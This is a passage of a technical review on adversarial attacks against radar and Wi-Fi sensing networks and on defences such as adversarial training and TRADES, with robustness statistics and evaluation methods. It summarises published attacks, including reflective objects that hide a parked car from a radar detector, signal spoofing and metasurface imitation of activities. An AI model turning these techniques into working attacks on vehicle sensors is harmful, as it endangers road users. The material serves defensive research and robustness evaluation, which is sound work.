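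A fair comparison for automotive radar would involve training one detector on clean frames and another on frames with interference, then testing both with and without an interference-removal network. It should also include a detector trained on that network's output, because the removal process leaves artefacts that don't occur in clean frames. The test set needs some recorded interference, since a network can learn features specific to the simulator.

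### Accidental and deliberate signals

Accidental interference reaches the network by the same route as an attacker's transmission, so training on simulated interference exposes the network to disturbances that a real transmitter can cause.

Unlike accidental interference, deliberate interference can be optimised against the network. Another car's radar has settings that suit its own driver, and its timing relative to the victim is a matter of chance. An attacker can look for the slope, delay and power that do the most harm and hold them for many frames. Oswald and Pernkopf justify their 80-degree limit partly because nearly equal slopes are rare in traffic, but an attacker can choose a slope close to the victim's.

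A designer can bring some of this optimisation into training without computing gradients. For each frame, the software draws ten sets of interference parameters, runs the current network on the frame with each set applied, and trains on the version with the highest loss. The chance that this version is among the worst 10% of all possible draws is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%, compared with 10% for a single draw. The parameter ranges should cover the slopes and powers that an attacker's transmitter can produce, including those that rarely occur in traffic, because the search cannot find anything outside them.

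## Measuring robustness and its cost in clean accuracy

Adversarial training usually raises a network's robust accuracy and lowers its clean accuracy. Both changes are easy to misjudge. Radar test sets are often small, so a drop of one or two percentage points in clean accuracy may be due to chance. Robust accuracy depends on the attack used to measure it, and a weak attack makes any network look robust.

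### Why accuracy and robustness can conflict

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) describes a simple task in which no classifier can be both highly accurate and robust. Each input has a label y of +1 or −1. One strong feature equals y with probability p, say 0.95. Each of d weak features equals ηy plus Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1, where η is small. A single weak feature barely helps predict the label, but averaging all d of them reduces the standard deviation of the noise to 1/√d. If η = 3/√d, the sign of this average matches the label 99.9% of the time.

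An attacker who can change every feature by ε = 2η can shift the means of the weak features from ηy to −ηy, so a classifier that averages them is wrong 99.9% of the time. If the weak features were the 16,384 cells of a 128 by 128 map, η would be 0.023 and ε would be 0.047, or about 0.26 dB if the receiver noise in each cell has a standard deviation of 5.6 dB. This change is too small to flip the strong feature, so a classifier that uses only that feature is 95% accurate with or without the attack.

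Tsipras and colleagues prove that a classifier with clean accuracy 1 − δ has a robust accuracy of at most

δp/(1 − p).

When p = 0.95, the strong feature is wrong in 5% of clean inputs, and a classifier with 99% clean accuracy can have at most 19% robust accuracy, while one with 96% can have at most 76%. A classifier can get the 5% right only by relying on the weak features. When an attacker alters one of the other 95%, the result has the same statistics as one of these rare inputs but the opposite label, so a classifier that gets the rare inputs right will get the attacked ones wrong.

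*Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) objects that this attack does not produce proper adversarial examples, because the other label is in fact more likely after the change, much as a perfect radar ghost does look like a car. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) argues that the conflict is not intrinsic to image classification, because images with different labels are far enough apart in standard datasets. Noisy radar maps would easily pass the same test, since two maps only need to differ by more than 2ε in a single cell, and receiver noise almost guarantees that. So a classifier that is accurate and robust on a given set of recordings probably exists, but training still has to find one that also works on new recordings.

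### How more data can reduce the conflict

Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, show that the conflict can come from having too little data. Their example fits a linear rule with three weights, always choosing the smallest weights that match the training data. The first two true weights are 1 and 0. The only training input, (0, 0, 1), carries no information about them, so the fit sets both to 0. Adding the input (1, 1, 0) with its correct output, 1, requires the two weights to add up to 1, and the smallest such pair is 0.5 and 0.5.

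The first weight is now closer to its true value, but the second is further away. If the second input has ten times the variance of the first in the test data, the mean squared error rises from 1 to 2.75, so adding a correctly labelled example has made the model worse. This can happen only when there is too little data to determine all the weights, so adding enough data removes the problem.

Raghunathan and colleagues found that adversarial training on CIFAR-10 reduced clean accuracy less as they added labelled images. In apparent contrast, Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training improved clean accuracy with few training images, most clearly on handwritten digits, but reduced it with many. These results can both be true if the loss in clean accuracy first grows and then shrinks as the training set gets larger. Raghunathan and colleagues cite a theoretical study by Min and colleagues,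 who found this pattern for small perturbations and a lasting conflict between robustness and clean accuracy for perturbations large enough to change the true label. A radar dataset with under 1,000 training recordings could be at any point on that curve.

Unlabelled data can also improve both clean and robust accuracy. In robust self-training, an ordinary network labels the unlabelled examples, and a second network then trains adversarially on all the data. With 500,000 unlabelled images, this raised the robust accuracy of PGD training on CIFAR-10 from 45.8% to 58.5% and its clean accuracy from 87.3% to 91.8%, compared with 95.2% for ordinary training. A test car records radar frames much faster than people can label them, so the method could suit automotive radar if the first network's labels are mostly right.

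The effect of adversarial training on clean accuracy also depends on the kind of perturbation. When Raghunathan and colleagues trained on the worst of ten random rotations and shifts of each image, clean accuracy rose from 94.6% to 95.0%.

### TRADES and the weight on robustness

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, divide the errors under attack into two parts:

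robust error = natural error + boundary error.

The natural error is the share of clean inputs that the network gets wrong. The boundary error is the share that it gets right but that lie within ε of a decision boundary, so an attack can change the answer. After ordinary training, Model A, the larger of the two spectrogram networks that Czerkawski and colleagues trained, had a natural error of 0.14 and a boundary error of 0.86. PGD training lowered the boundary error to 0.59 but raised the natural error to 0.21.

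The TRADES training method gives each part its own term in the loss:

J(f(x), y) + (1/λ) · max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of J(f(x), f(x + δ)),

where f(x) is the network's output. The first term compares the output for the clean input with the label. The second compares the outputs for the clean and altered inputs, as consistency training does, and needs no label. The search for δ resembles PGD but starts from a slightly noisy copy of the input, because the gradient of the second term is zero at δ = 0.

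The weight 1/λ sets the balance between the two terms. Zhang, Yu and colleagues measured its effect on CIFAR-10:

| Weight 1/λ | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under 20-step PGD |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.3% | 26.5% |
| 0.2 | 89.6% | 37.7% |
| 1 | 87.0% | 44.7% |
| 3 | 83.8% | 49.7% |
| 5 | 81.7% | 50.6% |

Raising the weight from 0.1 to 0.2 increases robust accuracy by 11 points and lowers clean accuracy by less than 2. Raising it from 3 to 5 increases robust accuracy by 1 point and lowers clean accuracy by 2. On the easier task of recognising handwritten digits, raising it from 0.1 to 5 lowers clean accuracy by only a quarter of a point.

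Czerkawski and colleagues report one setting of PGD training, which would fill one row of such a table. A network that lost 5 points of clean accuracy might have kept most of its robustness while losing only 2. Training at several weights would test this.

### Clean accuracy lost in radar studies

Shen, Chen and Zhong (2026), in *Robustness of Radar Intelligent Recognition Models Under Adversarial Samples Attacks*, classify air targets from high-resolution range profiles, which show a target's echo strength along the distance axis only. They combine three defences: fast adversarial training of the classifier, a denoising autoencoder meant to remove the perturbation from each input, and a final anomaly detector that checks for suspicious cases. On 6,000 measured samples of three types of target, the combination reduced the attack success rate to 9.2%. Clean accuracy fell by 2.1 points, and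 processing time increased by less than 20%.

| Study | Input | Defence | Clean accuracy | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Czerkawski and colleagues | Spectrogram, Model A | PGD examples | 86% → 79% | −7 |
| | Spectrogram, Model B | PGD examples | 89% → 84% | −5 |
| | Spectrogram, Model A | PGD examples and time shifts | 86% → 90% | +4 |
| | Spectrogram, Model B | PGD examples and time shifts | 89% → 84% | −5 |
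| | Cadence-velocity diagram, Model A | PGD examples | 88% → 87% | −1 |
| | Cadence-velocity diagram, Model B | PGD examples | 85% → 87% | +2 |
| Zhou, Yu and colleagues | Spectrogram, indoor activities | PGD examples | 95.83% → 94.79% | −1.04 |
| | Spectrogram, people in water | PGD examples | 88.73% → 87.17% | −1.56 |
| Shen and colleagues | Range profile | Three defences together | – | −2.1 |

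The 9.2% attack success rate in the study by Shen and colleagues reflects all three defences together, so the contribution of adversarial training is unclear. If training alone left 40% of attacks successful and each of the other two defences stopped half of those that reached it, the final rate would be 10%. It would be about the same if training stopped 90% of attacks and the other defences stopped almost none. The 2.1-point loss in clean accuracy is just as hard to attribute, because an autoencoder can blur useful detail and an anomaly detector can reject clean profiles. Removing each defence in turn would separate their effects, provided the attacker computes new perturbations against the remaining defences.

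An attack success rate also differs from the error rate under attack, because it usually counts only inputs that the network classified correctly before the attack. After PGD training on spectrograms, Model B was 84% accurate on clean data and 40% accurate under attack. Its error rate under attack was therefore 60%, while the attack success rate was 44/84, or 52%.

### Whether the drops exceed chance

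The standard error of an accuracy p measured on n recordings is

√(p(1 − p)/n).

For Czerkawski and colleagues, with n = 438 and p = 0.86, the standard error is 1.7 points. If the errors of the ordinary and hardened networks are unrelated, the standard error of the difference in their accuracy is 2.6 points for Model A and 2.3 for Model B. The drops of 7 and 5 points are then 2.7 and 2.2 standard errors, which would rarely happen by chance. With the cadence-velocity diagram, the changes of −1 and +2 points are within one standard error of zero, so they are compatible with no loss of accuracy but also with a loss of a few points.

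A paired comparison is more precise, because both networks classify the same recordings. If the ordinary network alone classifies b recordings correctly and the hardened one alone classifies c correctly, the drop in accuracy is (b − c)/n, with a standard error of about √(b + c)/n. Model A's drop is about 31 recordings. If b were 46 and c were 15, the standard error would be 1.8 points and the drop almost four standard errors. Radar studies could easily publish b and c alongside the accuracies.

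Zhou, Yu and colleagues don't give the size of their indoor test set, but it was probably 384 recordings, because all seven different indoor accuracies they report match a whole number of recordings out of 384. For example, 95.83% is 368 recordings and 94.79% is 364. The drop of 1.04 points would then be four recordings. Even if the two networks agreed on all the others, chance would make all four favour the same network one time in eight. Any further disagreements would weaken the evidence for a real drop.

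The drop on the recordings of people in water is no more certain. The dataset has about 3,000 clips, and if a quarter were used for testing, the standard error of the difference would be about 1.7 points, slightly more than the drop itself. Neighbouring clips also overlap by half, so they provide less information than the same number of separate recordings. Zhou, Yu and colleagues interpret both drops as consistent with the trade-off between robustness and accuracy, but their data are compatible with either a small loss of accuracy or none.

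A larger test set would show whether clean accuracy really drops. If the two networks' predictions differ on 3% of recordings, a one-point drop equals two standard errors with about 1,200 recordings.

### Repeated training runs and shared people

These standard errors cover only the choice of test recordings. Results also vary with the initial weights, the order of the training data and the random starts of the attack. Li, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, compare two training runs on photographs, identical except for the random seed. Clean accuracy was 53.6% in one and 55.9% in the other, a larger difference than either drop in Zhou, Yu and colleagues' results. If accuracy has a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs, five runs of each kind of training reduce the standard error of the difference to about one point.

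Recordings of the same person are also related. According to Zhou, Yu and colleagues, the Glasgow data come from 20 volunteers, which would mean about 22 of Czerkawski and colleagues' test recordings per person. A correlation of only 0.05 between errors on the same person's recordings would roughly double the variance, raising the standard error of an accuracy near 0.86 from 1.7 to 2.4 percentage points.

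How a study divides its data can affect clean accuracy more than adversarial training does. Yang and Yang (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks on Gait Recognition Based on Radar Micro-Doppler Signatures*, trained seven networks to identify six people by their walk. They cut the recordings into heavily overlapping one-second pieces, so similar spectrograms could end up in both the training and test sets. Accuracy was 95% to 99%. When they trained on the first eight walks and tested on the last two, it fell to between 72% and 84%. The networks lost 15 to 25 points, at least twice the largest loss from adversarial training in the table above.

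An identification system must be trained on the people it will identify, but an activity classifier usually has to work for people who were not in its training data, so its test set should contain only new people. Having the same volunteers in the training and test sets could also distort the measured loss of clean accuracy from adversarial training. Some of the fragile patterns that adversarial training removes may be habits of particular volunteers. Losing those patterns would lower accuracy for those volunteers but not for anyone else, so the 7-point drop might overstate the loss for new people.

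### Attacking the trained network

A convincing measurement of robust accuracy needs several attacks:

1. Measure accuracy at several budgets, from ε = 0 to a value large enough to erase the movement or object, and mark the ε used in training.
2. At each budget, double the number of PGD steps until accuracy stops falling.
3. Start PGD from several random points, and count a recording as correct only if the network gets it right every time.
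4. Run AutoAttack.
5. Transfer attacks from several substitute networks, some with ordinary and some with adversarial training.
6. Include every extra defence, such as a denoiser, in the gradient computation.
7. For each recording, keep the worst result of all the attacks.

A network's measured robustness depends on the attack used to test it. For one TRADES network, Zhang, Yu and colleagues found that increasing the number of PGD steps from 20 to 1,000 lowered accuracy only from 56.6% to 56.4%. Accuracy was 61.4% under DeepFool and 81.2% under their version of the Carlini-Wagner attack. Testing with only the last attack would have overestimated the network's robustness by about 25 points compared with PGD.

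AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein introduced in 2020, combines four attacks so that a designer need not tune each one. Two are forms of PGD that adjust their own step size. One increases the cross-entropy loss, and the other uses differences between the network's output scores, which helps when the network is so confident that the cross-entropy gradient vanishes. The third, FAB, looks for the smallest change that alters the network's answer. The fourth, Square Attack, makes random changes to square patches of the input and keeps those that help, without using gradients.

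The standard code may need adjusting for radar data. It keeps inputs between 0 and 1, which is wrong for complex spectrograms with negative values. The loss based on score differences needs at least three classes, so it does not work for a network that only decides between "person" and "no person".

### Signs of masked gradients

A network has masked gradients when its gradients no longer lead PGD to the perturbations that would fool it. The two runs that Li, Liang and colleagues compare are a clear example:

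| Run | Clean | Ten-step PGD | Square Attack | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | 53.6% | 24.4% | 24.3% | 20.3% |
| Unstable | 55.9% | 28.7% | 12.2% | 10.4% |

The unstable run scores higher on clean data and under PGD but is only about half as robust under AutoAttack. The clearest sign of gradient masking is that Square Attack does far more damage than PGD without access to gradients. Seven of ten runs with these settings were unstable, and all ten were when Li, Liang and colleagues halved the batch size to 128. Doubling the weight on robustness from 3 to 6 reduced the number of unstable runs to one in ten. This problem is worth watching for when a small radar dataset leads to the use of small batches.

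Li, Liang and colleagues also check whether PGD has finished its search. For an L∞ budget, their measure is

ε · Σ|gᵢ| − Σδᵢgᵢ,

where gᵢ is the gradient for cell i and δᵢ is its current change. This is the largest further increase in the loss that the gradient predicts within the budget. With ε = 0.03, a gradient of (2.0, −0.1) and a perturbation of (0.03, 0), it is 0.063 − 0.060 = 0.003, so little remains to gain. In an unstable run, the measure changed sharply while accuracy under PGD hardly moved.

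Another warning sign is a single-step attack that outperforms PGD, as in Guesmi and Alouani's results at their smallest budget. Others are higher accuracy on attacked than on clean data, as with two of the hardened lidar detectors, and accuracy that stays high even when ε is large enough to erase the signal. Radar processing can mask gradients even without a defence, for example by clipping values at the noise floor.

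The transferred attacks of Czerkawski and colleagues allow a partial check for gradient masking. With spectrograms as input, PGD damaged the adversarially trained Model A far more than any transferred attack did, so there is no sign of masking in that case.

With the cadence-velocity diagram, the adversarially trained Model B scored 0.80 under PGD but 0.78 under examples from the ordinarily trained Model A. The difference is about nine recordings and may be chance, but PGD, as the white-box attack, should have been clearly stronger. Taking the worse result for each recording would give a robust accuracy of at most 0.78, or 0.71 if the two attacks turned correct classifications into errors on entirely different recordings. The diagram's apparent robustness therefore needs testing with AutoAttack and more PGD steps.

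### A stronger transfer test on gait spectrograms

Yang and Yang designed GAC-Attack to transfer better between radar networks. It changes a spectrogram in up to 200 small steps so that a substitute network misidentifies the walker as a chosen person. Two additions keep the perturbation from depending too much on the substitute. The first accounts for which people the network treats as similar and steers the change away from identities other than the target. The second adds a loss computed on crops around the three regions with the strongest gradients. These regions often show arm and leg movements, which different networks are likely to use.

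The attack reached the chosen identity in 35.5% of cases on average, compared with 28.5% for the best existing method. These averages include attacks on the substitute itself, which nearly always succeed. Without them, the averages are about 24% and 18%. The attack's success rate averaged 46% between the four general image networks but only 15% when the target was one of three networks designed for radar.

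The original data split made the networks look more robust as well as more accurate. With the stricter split by walk, the average attack success rate rose from 35.5% to 46.8%.

The main experiments use a perturbation budget of ε = 16/255. With ResNet-50 as the substitute, the attack's success rate was 28.0% at 8/255, 46.6% at 16/255 and 54.1% at 32/255, so the second doubling of the budget added less than the first. These budgets have no fixed meaning in decibels, because the networks take coloured pictures of the spectrograms as input. The attack can change red, green and blue separately and create colours that match no echo strength. A test for radar should apply the same method to the spectrogram values before they are coloured.

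All seven networks had ordinary training, so the study doesn't show how well adversarial training resists GAC-Attack. Generating the examples to test this would take about nine minutes for 438 test recordings, based on the 1.25 seconds each example took with ResNet-18 as the substitute.

### Misses and false alarms by distance

For a detector, a single average can hide the errors that matter most, because distant objects have weak echoes and are usually a small part of the test set. In this invented example, an attack roughly doubles the overall miss rate but triples it for distant objects:

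| Distance | Share of objects | Missed without attack | Missed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 30 m | 80% | 2% | 3% |
| 30 to 60 m | 15% | 8% | 15% |
| Over 60 m | 5% | 20% | 60% |
| All | 100% | 3.8% | 7.7% |

A car travelling at 100 km/h needs about 83 m to stop if it brakes at 7 m/s² after a one-second delay, so early detection matters most for distant objects.

False alarms need a different denominator because they correspond to no real object. A rate per hour of driving in each distance band is easy to interpret. At 20 frames per second, one false alarm per 1,000 frames amounts to 72 an hour. The confidence threshold should be set on clean validation data and then stay fixed, because lowering it under attack would reduce misses but add false alarms.

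Dividing the results by distance leaves few objects in some bands. With 50 distant pedestrians and a miss rate of 20%, the standard error is 5.7 points. Fifty consecutive frames of one pedestrian provide less evidence than fifty different pedestrians, so the uncertainty should be estimated by comparing whole drives. Dividing the clean-data results by distance would also show whether adversarial training has made the detector miss distant pedestrians more often, even if its average score has hardly changed.

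## Testing trained networks against injected signals and reflective objects

A network that withstands PGD on stored radar maps may still fail when someone points a transmitter at the radar or fixes a reflector to a parked car. The same network may do better against other physical attacks than its robust accuracy suggests, because a real attacker cannot produce most of the changes that PGD makes.

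### When digital robustness carries over

Let F stand for the radar's processing, which turns raw samples s into the network's input. An injected signal q then changes that input by

d = F(s + q) − F(s).

A network that gives the correct output for every change within its L∞ budget ε also does so for d, provided no value in d exceeds ε in magnitude. This holds whether software or a transmitter caused the change. A PGD test can make it plausible that the network withstands every change within the budget, but cannot prove it.

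A transmitter cannot raise one cell and lower its neighbour at will, as PGD can, and the receiver's filter removes part of the transmitted signal. Accuracy under PGD at a given ε therefore often underestimates accuracy against real signals of that strength.

Real signals can be much stronger, though. The false target on the 60 dB map far exceeds a budget of ε = 0.1, so robust accuracy at that ε does not indicate how the network will respond to it.

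The need for precise timing also gives a radar limited protection. *Millimeter-Wave Automotive Radar Spoofing* (2022) demonstrated fake objects over the air on automotive-grade radars and found that the attacker did not need synchronisation, although Zhu, Miao and colleagues (2023) write in *TileMask* that earlier spoofing devices needed either a fixed distance to the radar or synchronisation to less than a nanosecond. Unlike a pattern computed from a network's gradient, which has to line up with the recording, a fake object only has to resemble an echo, at whatever distance it appears.

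### Ultra-wideband noise that arrives late

Guesmi and Alouani measured how much this kind of pattern depends on timing. They recorded road users on a university campus over three months with a 3 to 4 GHz ultra-wideband radar that has a range of 6 to 10 m. They trained a small convolutional network on 800 recordings, and it made about two errors on the 294 test recordings.

With ε = 0.002, PGD noise computed for each recording raised the error rate to 87%. When the same noise arrived with a random delay, the error rate was 1% (about three recordings), hardly higher than without an attack. At larger values of ε, the delay reduced the attack's success by at least 61%.

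The sampling rate helps explain the steep drop. The radar takes 7.69 billion samples a second, so a wave at 3.5 GHz completes a cycle in about 2.2 samples. A delay of one sample, equivalent to moving the transmitter back by 4 cm, shifts the wave's phase by 164 degrees. This almost reverses the wave, so noise that had pushed the network towards an error then pushes it away from that error.

Guesmi and Alouani next computed noise that would work for any recording and at any delay. At ε = 0.05, it was 30% more successful than an ordinary universal perturbation that arrived at random times. A filter that passed only the band of real echoes made it 20% less effective. Noise designed to stay within that band succeeded 84% of the time. An attacker who accounts for the limits on timing and bandwidth can therefore recover much of the lost success rate, but needs 25 times the amplitude at which the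 synchronised attack reached 87%.

At ε = 0.02, a 600-sample burst optimised by Guesmi and Alouani caused errors on more than 54% of the recordings, while white noise of the same length and ε caused errors on 17%. Testing a defence only with random noise would therefore make it look much better than it is.

### Training at ε = 0.002

Guesmi and Alouani also trained the network on PGD examples with ε = 0.002. After 500 epochs, it was still 99% accurate on clean recordings. Compared with ordinary training, accuracy fell by at most one of the 294 test recordings, so adversarial training did not measurably reduce clean accuracy.

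The hardened network withstood weak noise better than the ordinary one. Stronger noise "practically bypassed" the defence, as did noise that the attacker broadcast in a continuous loop. The strongest noise used elsewhere in the study has 25 times the amplitude allowed in training. Since a direct signal's amplitude is inversely proportional to distance, an attacker could increase it 25-fold with the same equipment by moving from 50 m to 2 m away.

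The failure against stronger noise is expected, given the training budget. Looped noise repeats a burst of 50 samples across all 660, which multiplies the burst's energy by about 13 but leaves its L∞ norm unchanged. If each value stayed below 0.002, the training budget ε would already cover the looped noise at every possible delay. An attack that succeeded within that limit would mean that training had missed the worst perturbations, while success above it would mean only that ε was too small.

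Guesmi and Alouani's threat model includes a software-defined radio and a directional antenna, but their algorithms add the noise numerically to recorded echoes. They report that the attack worked at several distances when the noise was strong enough and failed without a clear line of sight, but they describe no transmitter set-up and give no measurements for these tests. Their experiment is best read as a digital test with realistic limits on timing and frequency.

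In other radio tasks, too, adversarial training protects less against perturbations stronger than those used in training. *Robust Eavesdropping in the Presence of Adversarial Communications for RF Fingerprinting* (2025) studies networks that identify a transmitter by small imperfections in its signal. FGSM and PGD training protected them against weak perturbations, but the protection began to fade once the perturbation's power exceeded −27 dB relative to the signal's.

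### Physical limits on Wi-Fi perturbations

*Towards Trustworthy Wi-Fi CSI-based Sensing* (Gopalakrishnan and Hailes, 2025) shows how much physical limits can reduce an attack's success on another type of sensor. The benchmark tests attacks on five kinds of network that recognise activities or people from Wi-Fi channel measurements. The constrained version of each attack smooths the perturbation over time and spreads it over neighbouring frequencies and antennas, as a real radio channel would. It also penalises measurements that look statistically unlike clean ones. Its total energy limit is the same as in the unconstrained version.

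| Attack on activity recognition | Dataset | Success without constraints | Success with constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| White-box | NTU-Fi | 53.5% | 27.1% |
| | CSI-Bench | 75.4% | 19.3% |
| Transferred from another network | NTU-Fi | 8.8% | 3.5% |
| | CSI-Bench | 14.4% | 5.0% |
| Universal | NTU-Fi | 59.1% | 30.3% |
| | CSI-Bench | 72.3% | 20.5% |

The constraints cut attack success by about half or more in every row. Gopalakrishnan and Hailes conclude that testing with unconstrained attacks greatly overestimates the real danger. They also note that their constraints only approximate a real channel, since they altered stored measurements instead of transmitting signals.

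Part of the drop may come from a weaker search. The unconstrained attack allows every perturbation that the constrained attack does, so constraints cannot raise the success rate of the strongest possible attack. Yet in person identification on CSI-Bench, constrained attacks succeeded 5.4% of the time and unconstrained ones 2.2%. At least one search must have missed perturbations that work, and the constrained success rates in the table could be too low for the same reason.

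Gopalakrishnan and Hailes also hardened the networks by training them on perturbations with 1% of the signal's energy, then attacked them with perturbations at 10%, which is 3.2 times the amplitude. For activity recognition, the networks' average accuracy fell from 95.2% on clean data to 36.3% under attack on NTU-Fi, and from 84.4% to 9.0% on CSI-Bench. On NTU-Fi the standard deviation between results was 41 points, so some networks held up well and others failed almost completely. Gopalakrishnan and Hailes give no separate figures for the hardened networks under constrained attacks, which would have been the best evidence of whether the training helps against real signals.

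### Reflective objects on a parked car

In a road test, Zhu and colleagues attacked RODNet, a network that detects road users in maps of range and direction from a 77 GHz FMCW radar. They drove towards a parked car 40 times without the attack and 40 times with two small reflective objects on its rear. The objects changed how strongly different parts of the car reflected towards the radar.

RODNet detected the unaltered car in 95% of 2,243 frames and the altered one in 7% of 2,316. Results were similar in four surroundings, including streets with passing vehicles and pedestrians, but depended on distance:

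| Distance | Detected without the objects | Detected with the objects |
|---|---|---|
| 14 to 20 m | 89% | 0% |
| 8 to 14 m | 95% | 0% |
| 2 to 8 m | 97% | 20% |

Even at 30 km/h, a car that brakes at 7 m/s² after a one-second delay needs about 13 m to stop, so the occasional detections within 8 m would come too late. The objects also reduced the network's detection of a person from 89% of frames to 5%.

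Zhu and colleagues compared their objects with simpler ways of hiding the car:

| Change | Frames in which RODNet missed the car |
|---|---|
| None | 5% |
| Two metal boards at random angles | 7% |
| A spoofed object | 15% |
| Two metal boards with optimised sizes, positions and angles | 30% |
| The two reflective objects | 93% |

The boards placed at random angles had almost no effect, so a developer who tests a network by attaching metal sheets to a car at random will learn little about its worst-case performance.

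The 15% for the spoofed object shows that RODNet resists the spoofing method tested, but a signal optimised against the network might do much better. Zhu and colleagues argue that spoofing fails because the network recognises the pattern of echoes from the whole car, which an added object leaves intact. However, they used a method designed to mislead conventional processing, which looks for the strongest reflection, and did not optimise the signal against RODNet. They also added it to the received signals in software instead of transmitting it.

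Keeping the network's weights secret gives only partial protection. Zhu and colleagues tested objects computed for RODNet against three other detectors, which missed the car in 50% to 72% of frames. The attack still worked in around 80% of frames when the objects were 7 cm out of place.

### Retraining with altered echoes

*TileMask* includes a defence that resembles adversarial training but works on physical quantities. Zhu and colleagues first divided a simulated car into small surfaces and calculated how much the echo from each influenced detection. A few areas, mostly those with strong echoes, accounted for much of the influence, and covering them was enough to hide the car.

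For retraining, they added the simulated car's echoes to the training signals and randomly changed the amplitudes from the 30% of surfaces with the most influence. They also extended the training loss to

L + 0.01 · |W_I − W_U|,

where L is the ordinary loss, W_I is the average influence of those surfaces and W_U is that of the rest. The extra term penalises the network for relying on a few places. In simulation, the attack's success fell as follows:

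| Network | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| RODNet | 92% | 34% |
| RODNet-hgwi | 87% | 30% |
| RODCSN | 85% | 35% |
| SENet | 95% | 46% |

Random changes help here because the software varies the same thing the attacker controls, which is the echo strengths of a limited number of parts of the car. Random changes can cover the few parameters of a ghost target for the same reason. Choosing the echo strengths by gradient instead would make the method adversarial training and might reduce the remaining 34%.

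Zhu and colleagues do not report how often the retrained networks miss an unaltered car. They count every frame in which the network misses the car as a successful attack, so if retraining made the networks miss unaltered cars more often, some of the misses in the 34% would have happened without the objects. They also tested the defence only in simulation. The improvement may well carry over to the road, because their simulator had predicted the original attack well, with 92% success in 200 simulated scenes and 93% on the road, but nobody has driven the retrained network towards a real car with the objects on it. A road test should also allow larger objects, because an attacker could respond to the defence by covering more of the car.

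### Signals that reproduce a different event

Adversarial training assumes that the altered input still contains evidence of the right answer. *Spoofing Wireless Sensing with Metasurface-based Physical Deepfakes* (Kortz, Natarajkumar and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that breaks this assumption. The attack uses a metasurface, a panel whose reflections a computer can switch, to reproduce the channel measurements of a recorded event, so an empty room can produce nearly the same Wi-Fi measurements as a room where someone is walking.

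Kortz and colleagues trained a classifier on genuine recordings of five activities, and it correctly identified the activity in 92% of new recordings. When they imitated the activities with the metasurface, the classifier reported the intended activity in 58% of cases if an extra antenna in the room supplied the attacker's measurements, and in 34% if the attacker had practised on a copy of the set-up elsewhere, compared with 20% for guessing. The experiment used Wi-Fi at 20 MHz bandwidth in a static room, which is a very different setting from a 77 GHz radar on a moving car.

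Adversarial training could even make this attack easier. It trains the network to label everything within ε of a genuine recording of walking as "walking". An imitation with small errors may fall inside that region, and the hardened network would then accept it, whereas an ordinary network might reject it because of those errors. This is a prediction, since Kortz and colleagues did not test hardened networks. It is still a reason to include convincing imitations in any physical test and to score them separately.

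The defences they suggest work outside the classifier. A receiver can check whether measurements from several links agree, or hop to frequencies that the metasurface cannot cover. *A Survey on Reconfigurable Intelligent Surfaces Towards Practical Deployments* (2025) likewise advises checking whether a target is consistent across time, viewpoints, frequencies and sensors. Such surfaces can create or hide targets without transmitting, so monitoring the band for unexpected transmissions would miss them.

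False Doppler shifts, which mimic changes of speed, can also mislead a classifier. In *The micro-Doppler Attack Against AI-based Human Activity Classification from Wireless Signals*, Loupa, Argyriou and Liu (2025) simulated a Wi-Fi transmitter that adds such shifts to its own signal. A receiver used this signal to distinguish five classes made up of pedestrians, cyclists and pairs of them. The shifts reduced its accuracy from 88.5% to less than 10%, which is worse than random guessing. A car radar transmits the chirps it detects, so an outsider could not attack it in exactly this way.

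Loupa and colleagues did not test a defence. Training on shifted spectrograms would probably help against a constant shift, because it is a single number and easy to sample. However, their default pedestrian moves at 1.3 m/s and their default cyclist at 4.5 m/s, so a network that learns to ignore overall speed loses a useful way to tell them apart. A shift that varies from one Wi-Fi frame to the next also blurs the pattern made by moving arms and legs, which may leave the network little to recognise.

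Dorje and colleagues' attacks on millimetre-wave body scanners are the closest to injected FMCW signals. Hiding an object took more power against learned imaging algorithms than against classical ones, but much of the difference comes from one learned algorithm, which took 12.5 times the power of the sensing signal to attack, while the other four averaged 2.6. None of them had adversarial training, so the comparison shows only that learned processing isn't always the weakest part of a system. Dorje and colleagues suggest a defence "similar in spirit to adversarial training" as future work.

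### Training on signals with random delay, gain and phase

Signal-level adversarial training adds the perturbation to the raw samples and runs the radar's processing before the network sees the result. It also varies whatever the attacker cannot control. The objective becomes

min over θ of E[ max over q in Q of E_{τ,g,φ}[ J(θ, F(s + g · e^(jφ) · q(t − τ)), y) ] ].

Here Q is the set of signals a transmitter could produce within limits on bandwidth, duration and power, τ is the delay, g is the gain and φ is the phase. The inner average over τ, g and φ is called expectation over transformation. Xing and colleagues use such an average to compute attacks on simulated radar jamming data, and the same calculation can generate training examples.

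The maximum comes before the inner average because the attacker has to choose the signal without knowing the delay and phase it will arrive with. If the training also searched for the worst delay and phase, it would prepare the network for an attacker with perfect timing. In the ultra-wideband experiment, perfect timing raised the attack's success rate from 1% to 87% at the same ε.

An injected signal can weaken or strengthen an echo in the same cell, depending on their relative phase. If the echo has amplitude 1 and the injected signal has amplitude 0.8, opposite phases give a combined amplitude of 0.2, which is 14 dB weaker than the echo alone. With a random phase, the combined amplitude ranges from 0.2 to 1.8 and falls below 0.5 only about one time in six. Random phase therefore makes attacks that cancel echoes unreliable but hardly changes attacks that add strong false peaks. Training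 on random phases directs the network's capacity towards false-peak attacks.

One round of training could run like this:

1. Take a batch of raw frames, and keep some of them unaltered.
2. Take a signal q from a stored collection, or start a new one at random.
3. Draw several combinations of delay, gain and phase, and add q to the frames with each one.
4. Apply the receiver's filter and clipping, and then the radar's normal processing.
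5. Average the gradients over the draws, adjust q, and return it to the limits of Q.
6. After a few such steps, make fresh draws and train the network on the results.

The stored collection keeps q from depending on a single recording, which matches a roadside attacker who must prepare the signal in advance. It also saves computation, because updating an existing q by one step takes only eight gradient computations. Creating a new q for every batch, with 20 steps and eight draws per step, would take about 160 before each weight update. Some of the signals should still restart from scratch in every epoch, or the network may learn to resist little beyond the stored signals.

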